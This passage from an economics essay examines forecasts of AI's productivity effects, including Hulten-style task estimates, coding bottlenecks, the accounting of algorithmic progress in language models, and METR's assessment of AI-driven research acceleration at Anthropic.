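A worker with AI would then be 2.75 times as productive as one without it, a gain of 175.1 percent. Multiplying this gain by the share of tasks and the labor share gives 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9 percent.

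Two of the inputs, 19.9 and 57 percent, are Acemoglu's. Changing the others one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% |
| With the 81.3 percent effect that Merali measured | 2.1% |
| With the 175.1 percent effect that he projected | 4.6% |
| Also assuming that businesses use AI for every task it could affect | 19.9% |

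The larger effect per task multiplies the result by 6.5, and dropping the 23 percent multiplies it by another 4.3. So the experiment alone only triples Acemoglu's estimate. The rest comes from assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how widely businesses will use it.

Merali drops the 23 percent figure because running an AI model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is a good reason to reject the figure, which came from research on computer vision, where building a system for one workplace can cost more than it saves. But a low price doesn't guarantee that businesses will use AI for all suitable tasks, let alone by the middle of the decade.

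Recent adoption data suggest that Acemoglu's assumption was too low. His inputs imply that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks (0.199 × 0.23) after ten years. By the end of 2025, people were already using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the 5.7 percent includes tasks where AI helped only slightly. Still, adoption will probably keep rising.

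### How much faster did people work?

The 81.3 percent also calls for caution because Merali averaged earnings per minute, which gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. Suppose two workers each take 20 minutes over a $15 task, earning $0.75 a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other 35. Average earnings rise 129 percent, to $1.71 a minute, even though the pair still complete two tasks in a combined 40 minutes.

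Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Merali reports an average of about 26 minutes per task for all participants and about 25 minutes for those without AI. The two averages may cover different sets of tasks, but they are hard to reconcile with AI cutting the typical time almost in half. The total time people spent with and without AI would be a better basis for estimating cost savings.

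The gains also differed by type of task. AI added $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but only $0.18 on tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets and email, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. The $0.18 figure probably understates what AI can do now, because participants had only a text chatbot, while today's agents can operate the tools themselves.

### A theorem about small changes

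Merali multiplies by a productivity gain, but the task version of the theorem uses a cost saving. The two are nearly equal only when effects are small. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 1 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 36 percent of the original time, so the saving is 64 percent, while the productivity gain is 175 percent. A saving can never exceed 100 percent. With the 64 percent saving, the formula gives 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57 ≈ 7 percent.

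Neither number is exactly right, because with changes this large the result depends on how spending responds. Economists describe the response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, people buy everything in fixed proportions whatever it costs. If σ is 1, they buy more of what becomes cheap, just enough to keep its share of spending constant. Above 1, that share grows. With σ the same throughout the economy, the gain is

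gain = [s × m^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)) − 1

Here s is the share of costs that AI affects and m is the factor by which it multiplies the productivity of that work. When σ is 1, the formula becomes m^s − 1. Merali's inputs are s = 0.199 × 0.57 ≈ 0.113 and m = 2.75. Acemoglu's are s ≈ 0.026 and m = 1.27, if one reads his 27 percent as a productivity gain.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain with Acemoglu's inputs | Gain with Merali's inputs | Share of spending on the affected work afterward (Merali's inputs) |
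|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 8% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 12% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 20% | 26% |

The choice of σ hardly matters for Acemoglu's small numbers, and the theorem works well there, but it changes the answer by a factor of two and a half for Merali's. His 20 percent is exact when σ is 2, which would mean that spending on AI-assisted work grows from 11 to 26 percent of the economy. That could happen if cheaper analysis led people to buy far more of it. But he also assumes that the economy's task structure stays fixed, which fits better with a gain of 8 to 12 percent.

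Using the fifth year, by contrast, understates the gain. A ten-year forecast should use AI's effect in the tenth year, when workers would be 4.2 times as productive if the same trend held. The gain would then be 9 percent if σ is 0, 18 percent if it is 1 and 36 percent if it is 2. When σ is 0, further progress would add little because the affected work already costs very little. Even if AI did that work for free, the gain would be only 13 percent.

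### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

Comparing published estimates takes some care, because some are for TFP and others for labor productivity. When TFP rises, new equipment becomes more profitable and businesses buy more of it. If they keep investing until capital has grown as much as output, then

gain in labor productivity ≈ gain in TFP ÷ labor share

With a labor share of 0.6, a TFP gain of 1.1 percent a year therefore becomes a labor productivity gain of about 1.8 percent.

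Those two numbers come from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, researchers at the company, had Claude judge how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken without AI. The average was roughly an hour and a half, and they estimated that Claude cut it by about 80 percent. They then applied Hulten's theorem, assuming that the whole economy adopts AI of that quality over ten years. The method leaves out the time people spend checking the answers after a conversation ends. Anthropic later lowered the labor productivity figure to roughly 1 percentage point a year to account for tasks that Claude gets wrong.

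In 2025, the OECD published estimates by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues that combined task-level gains with scenarios for how quickly firms adopt AI. The same year, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise the level of productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035.

| Estimate | Measure | Total over ten years | Percentage points a year |
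|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | TFP | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, before the correction for errors | TFP | 12% | 1.1 |
| Merali | TFP | 20% | 1.8 |
| OECD, for the United States and Britain | Labor productivity | 4–14% | 0.4–1.3 |
| Anthropic, before the correction for errors | Labor productivity | 20% | 1.8 |

Merali's estimate and Anthropic's second figure look identical, but Merali's is for TFP. With his labor share of 0.57, it would imply that AI raises annual labor productivity growth by about 3.2 percentage points.

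The estimates of AI's contribution to TFP growth range from 0.07 to 1.8 percentage points a year. When Müller and Watson extrapolated past TFP growth over ten years, their basic range for all TFP growth, not just the part from AI, was slightly narrower, at 0.3 to 1.8 percent. So starting from a known cause has not made the forecasts more precise. It does make disagreements easier to investigate, because forecasters can check the share of tasks and the saving per task against new data, which they can't do with an average of past residuals.

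### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to test whether task gains reach final output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones and compared the two groups afterward.

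Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and the number of software releases by 30 percent. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that new apps also became more common in four large app stores from early 2025, but downloads and reviews didn't rise to match.

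Part of the gap comes from the method of measurement. Agents that work alone can't release software, so Demirer and colleagues did not calculate these agents' effect on releases. The fairer comparison is probably between 140 and 30 percent.

A gap that large is consistent with Hulten's theorem, which weights the saving from faster coding by coding's share of costs. Suppose coding takes 40 of the 100 hours that go into a release, and planning, testing and review take the rest. If AI makes coding 2.4 times as fast, the 40 hours become 17 and a release takes 77 hours. The same team can then produce 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 67 percent. A forecaster makes a mistake only by applying the coding gain to a programmer's whole salary.

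In that example, though, commits would also rise by only 30 percent. In the data they more than doubled, so developers were committing far more changes for each release. Some of the extra code may have made the software better. But if much of it was unnecessary or unused, 140 percent overstates the cost saving even on coding, because a cost saving is a reduction in the cost of the same work.

Evidence from whole companies supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares early adopters of AI tools with late adopters and non-adopters, using data on 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code. The increase in finished tasks and projects was small and not statistically significant, and the results rule out an increase in output of more than 12 percent. The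 tasks had not become larger either, judging by a machine-learning estimate of how long each should take.

Chen and Stratton traced the problem to code review, in which one engineer checks another's work before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. Some of the time AI saved in writing code was therefore lost in review, and an estimate based only on the coding task would miss that extra review time. The researchers later extended their data to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, takes the extended data as support for his view that developers can't read code as fast as AI produces it.

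Merali found a similar limit in the quality of office work. On analysis and writing tasks, expert graders gave people without AI an average of 3.5 out of 7, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People who worked with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they used, so people using the strongest models produced worse work than those models did alone.

These bottlenecks need not last. If a firm had good reason to trust AI's work, it could let AI do more of the reviewing or accept its reports with fewer edits. So the measured gap between task gains and final output reflects how firms work today, and a ten-year forecast also needs an estimate of how quickly that will change.

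### Gains that cost savings leave out

A new product has no old cost to reduce, so it doesn't appear in the sum. If AI lets every schoolchild have a private tutor, the estimate includes only the savings on tutoring that families already bought.

Task-level estimates also leave out the gains from reorganizing work. A study of electric motors in old factory buildings would have missed the later gain from new layouts. Most experiments with AI have the same limitation, because researchers give people a new tool for a task designed before the tool existed.

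Faster research could be the most important omission. Suppose research makes up 3 percent of the economy's costs and contributes 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and AI cuts the cost of a given amount of research by 20 percent. The task-level estimate is a one-time gain of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 percent. But if laboratories keep spending as much as before, they can do 25 percent more research. If discoveries rise in proportion, research contributes 1 percentage point a year instead of 0.8. That raises TFP by about 2 percent over ten years, and the gain keeps growing after that. Discoveries may well rise by less, since laboratories have bottlenecks and new ideas may become harder to find.

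Most estimates also hold AI's abilities fixed at one date. Acemoglu's savings are for AI as it was around 2023, and Anthropic's are for Claude in 2025. Merali lets the effect on each task grow but keeps the share of affected tasks at 19.9 percent, although a better model should also be useful for more tasks. Doubling that share would double his result.

These omissions mostly make the estimates too low, while the bottlenecks in software make them too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

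### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

If forecasters have generally underestimated AI, the higher estimates in the table may be the better ones. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with what had happened, and found that AI had progressed faster than almost everyone predicted. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

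Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most, yet he predicted that AI would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than a thousand expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July.

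Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors in another survey, where most median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The clearest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62 percent and AI scored 82 percent.

None of these forecasts was about productivity. The closest was about the share of work tasks done with AI, which most forecasters expected to reach 4 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 5.7 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that none have appeared.

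If AI improved much faster than people expected but GDP grew no faster than expected, either AI's abilities affect output less than they assumed, or the effect takes longer to appear. This is only weak evidence, because it was easy to predict that there would be no large effect yet, and a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would fit that prediction.

Todd's results are a reason to raise the inputs to a task-level estimate that depend on what AI can do, which are the saving per task and the share of tasks affected. They don't show how much of that saving reaches final output. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, a 30 percent increase in code had produced at most a 12 percent increase in finished work.

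## Algorithmic progress: the unexplained term in AI forecasts

Task-level estimates depend on how good AI will become, and forecasts of AI progress also have a residual. Developers train language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The models predict better when trained with more text or more computing power ("compute", measured in arithmetic operations). But they have improved more than growth in these inputs explains, and researchers call the extra improvement algorithmic progress.

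Forecasters often extrapolate compute and algorithmic progress separately and then multiply them. If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each unit 2.8 times as productive, "effective compute" grows about elevenfold. Outsiders can roughly estimate compute from chip orders and power bills, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by subtracting compute's contribution from the total improvement in performance.

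### The calculation beside Solow's

The two formulas look much alike:

Solow residual = growth of output − weighted growth of capital and labor

algorithmic progress = growth of effective compute − growth of compute

Effective compute is what a model built with an earlier year's methods would need to match the new model's performance. If the new model used 10 units and the old methods would need 80, algorithmic progress is 80 ÷ 10 = 8-fold. (In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction.)

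| | Solow residual | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Output in constant prices | Accuracy at predicting text |
| Measured inputs | Capital and labor | Compute, which reflects model size and amount of text |
| Weights | Income shares | Exponents estimated from past models |
| Quality that is easy to miss | Schooling, better machines | Better text |

The weights are where the analogy fails. Researchers seldom train the huge old-style model, so they calculate its needs from a scaling law, an equation that links performance to inputs. A simple version is

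L = A ÷ C^e

Here C is compute, A is a constant, and L is the loss, which measures how far the model's text predictions fall short of the best possible ones. The exponent e works like Solow's elasticities, since 1 percent more compute lowers the loss by about e percent. Solow could replace his elasticities with income shares, but compute's effect on the loss has no market price, so AI researchers have to estimate e by comparing models.

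*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures an exponent of 0.093, while a well-known earlier study it cites found 0.154 with different text. Suppose compute grows tenfold and the loss falls by a third. With an exponent of 0.093, the old methods would have needed 78 times the original compute to reach that loss, so algorithmic progress is 7.8-fold. With 0.154, they would have needed 14 times the original compute, so algorithmic progress is 1.4-fold.

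Estimating the weights from past data also brings back Barro's problem of separating investment from technology, because AI developers increased compute in the same years that they improved their methods.

But AI researchers need only a few chips to train a small model with the methods of 2012, whereas growth accountants can't rerun the American economy of 1949 with the methods of 1909.

### How fast the compute requirement fell

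*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collects results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fits a scaling law to them. In this law, better methods make a model perform as if it were larger and trained on more text, and each of these gains grows at a constant annual rate. Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

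Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Computer chips improved much more slowly. The study found no strong evidence that the pace of algorithmic progress had changed during the period it covered, although the data were too noisy to rule out a modest change.

Extrapolating over 2014–23, they estimated that better methods were worth about 22,000 times more compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold. Measured in factors of ten, compute supplied 6 of the 10.3, or 58 percent of the growth. Solow's measured input, capital per hour, had supplied only about an eighth of the growth in output per hour.

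The figure of 22,000 is much less certain than it looks. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months compounds to a gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months to about 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain anywhere near that large. They also warn that some innovations may work only at large scale.

### Testing the innovations one by one

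Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain much as Jorgenson and Griliches had tried to explain the Solow residual, except that Gundlach's team could run experiments. They took a small transformer, the dominant model design since 2017, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations were each worth less than a doubling of compute.

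Together, all the innovations tested, including the move to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, overstating how much progress they explain. Adding estimates from other studies for better text and a few further innovations brought the total to about 76-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following account:

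| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Dividing compute better between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |
| All | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

This leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, but the 3,360-fold gain covers 2012–23, while Ho and colleagues' figure covers 2014–23. Comparing annual rates avoids this mismatch. The 3,360-fold gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, against Ho and colleagues' 2.83-fold, so it explains about 70 percent of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

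Most of that explanation depends on an extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading models of 2023, and a small error in the exponents would change the figure of 352 considerably. Jorgenson and Griliches extrapolated in a similar way when they applied factory machine hours to houses and farmland. The LSTM might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning it as they have transformers. The experiments do show directly that the transformer's advantage grew over the range of sizes tested.

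In Ho and colleagues' statistical model, by contrast, the transformer's advantage barely depends on scale. The estimated gain is 7.2-fold at the scale of the largest models in 2024 and 6.6-fold with a thousandth of the compute. More of the gain therefore goes into the general time trend.

### What scale-dependence does to an extrapolation

A forecaster who treats the historical rate as a trend in time expects efficiency to grow 2.83-fold a year, or about 180-fold in five years, regardless of compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, only the 2.6-fold gain from other innovations over eleven years, about 9 percent a year, is independent of scale. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 1.5-fold in five years if compute stopped growing and nobody invented a better design.

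Scale-dependence resembles Solow's idea of embodiment, in which new technology reaches production only through new equipment. An innovation can already exist, but only developers who buy more compute get its full benefit. A shortage of chips or electricity would then slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth, and a forecast that extrapolates the two separately would miss the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

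The measured rate also depends on which older models the new ones are compared with. In a series of increasingly large modern transformers that all use one further innovation equivalent to doubling compute at every scale, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who applies the 63 percent to today's transformers will wrongly predict an elevenfold gain in five years. The choice of baseline seems to have mattered less for Abramovitz, whose measured rise in productivity went from 175 to 250 percent when he changed his base period.

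The residual may be both overestimated and misnamed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's 2025 argument that Ho and colleagues' figure may be about ten times too high, because compute and measured efficiency rose together. They also cite a September 2026 podcast publication by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Ho and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better text from the effect of using the same text better. If Patel and Han are right, "algorithmic progress" is as misleading a name as "technical change" was when Solow's residual included the effect of increased schooling over forty years.

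Both main studies stop in 2023, so they leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One 2025 estimate equates the change to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models also cost more to run. Neither historical rate therefore measures AI progress in 2026.

### Anthropic's faster progress, measured from outside

The nonprofit evaluator METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and its assessment rests partly on internal data that outsiders normally never see.

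METR measured the pace with Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

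The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend. A forecaster without access to those models could easily have mistaken a faster trend for a one-time gain.

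To find the cause of the acceleration, METR looked at training compute, staffing, AI use and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that AI's help with research now accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain.

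If progress has sped up from 1 unit a year to 2 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI adds 0.8 units a year and the pace without it would be 1.2. If the new pace is instead 1.4, the estimate for all developers, the same share gives AI only 0.32 units. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain even if the 80 percent share is correct, because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

Outsiders have the estimated acceleration and METR's judgment of its cause, but they can't check that judgment properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redactions, along with key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without the redacted figures, outsiders can't repeat the subtraction. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up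 other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Research compute as a rival explanation

Training compute is only part of what an AI company uses. Researchers also need compute for the experiments in which they try out ideas, and ruling out faster growth in the one doesn't rule out faster growth in the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that looks very much like a production function:

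research progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI. If AI doubles what researchers can do, the company has good reason to double their compute too, so they can test the extra ideas. Progress then doubles, with 55 percent of the gain coming from labor and 45 percent from compute. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent (0.55 × 80) for AI's direct help and 36 percent for research compute.

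The split affects how useful AI must have been. To double progress, AI would have had to make research labor about 3.5 times as productive if research compute hadn't changed, but only twice as productive if compute had grown in proportion.

Tadepalli shows that METR's figure may combine two causes, but not how much research compute Anthropic added. The weights also come from a model of research, not from income shares. And if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of the whole 80 percent. A forecaster needs Tadepalli's division to estimate the effect of a chip shortage, but should count the indirect effect too when estimating what would have happened without AI.

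The timing of the acceleration is another reason for caution. In a forum comment, Popst noted that Epoch AI's index had already sped up in 2024, at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. He suggested that companies were scaling up new training methods from a very small base, which would speed up progress temporarily. The 2024 speed-up shows that AI progress can accelerate without much help from AI, though it doesn't count directly against METR's result because it falls largely within METR's comparison period.

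The attribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains its two conditions: progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If research compute explains enough of the acceleration, the same index scores might not meet the second condition.

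### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and reports that it has also contributed to a faster launch schedule. Faster releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same yearly improvement among more models. A "major factor" could also mean a fifth of the gain or most of it.

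Suppose another developer's new model scores well above the trend, and the developer credits more compute and better organization instead of AI. In growth-accounting terms, the developer is attributing the extra performance partly to a measured input and partly to something like intangible capital. That explanation could be right even if METR is right about Anthropic, because companies may differ in how they use AI and how fast they add compute. But a single score above the trend is weaker evidence of acceleration than a year of faster progress.

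Steady progress on a capability index wouldn't show that AI had contributed nothing. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a company could need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace. Its index would then look the same as that of a company where research had not become harder and AI did not help.
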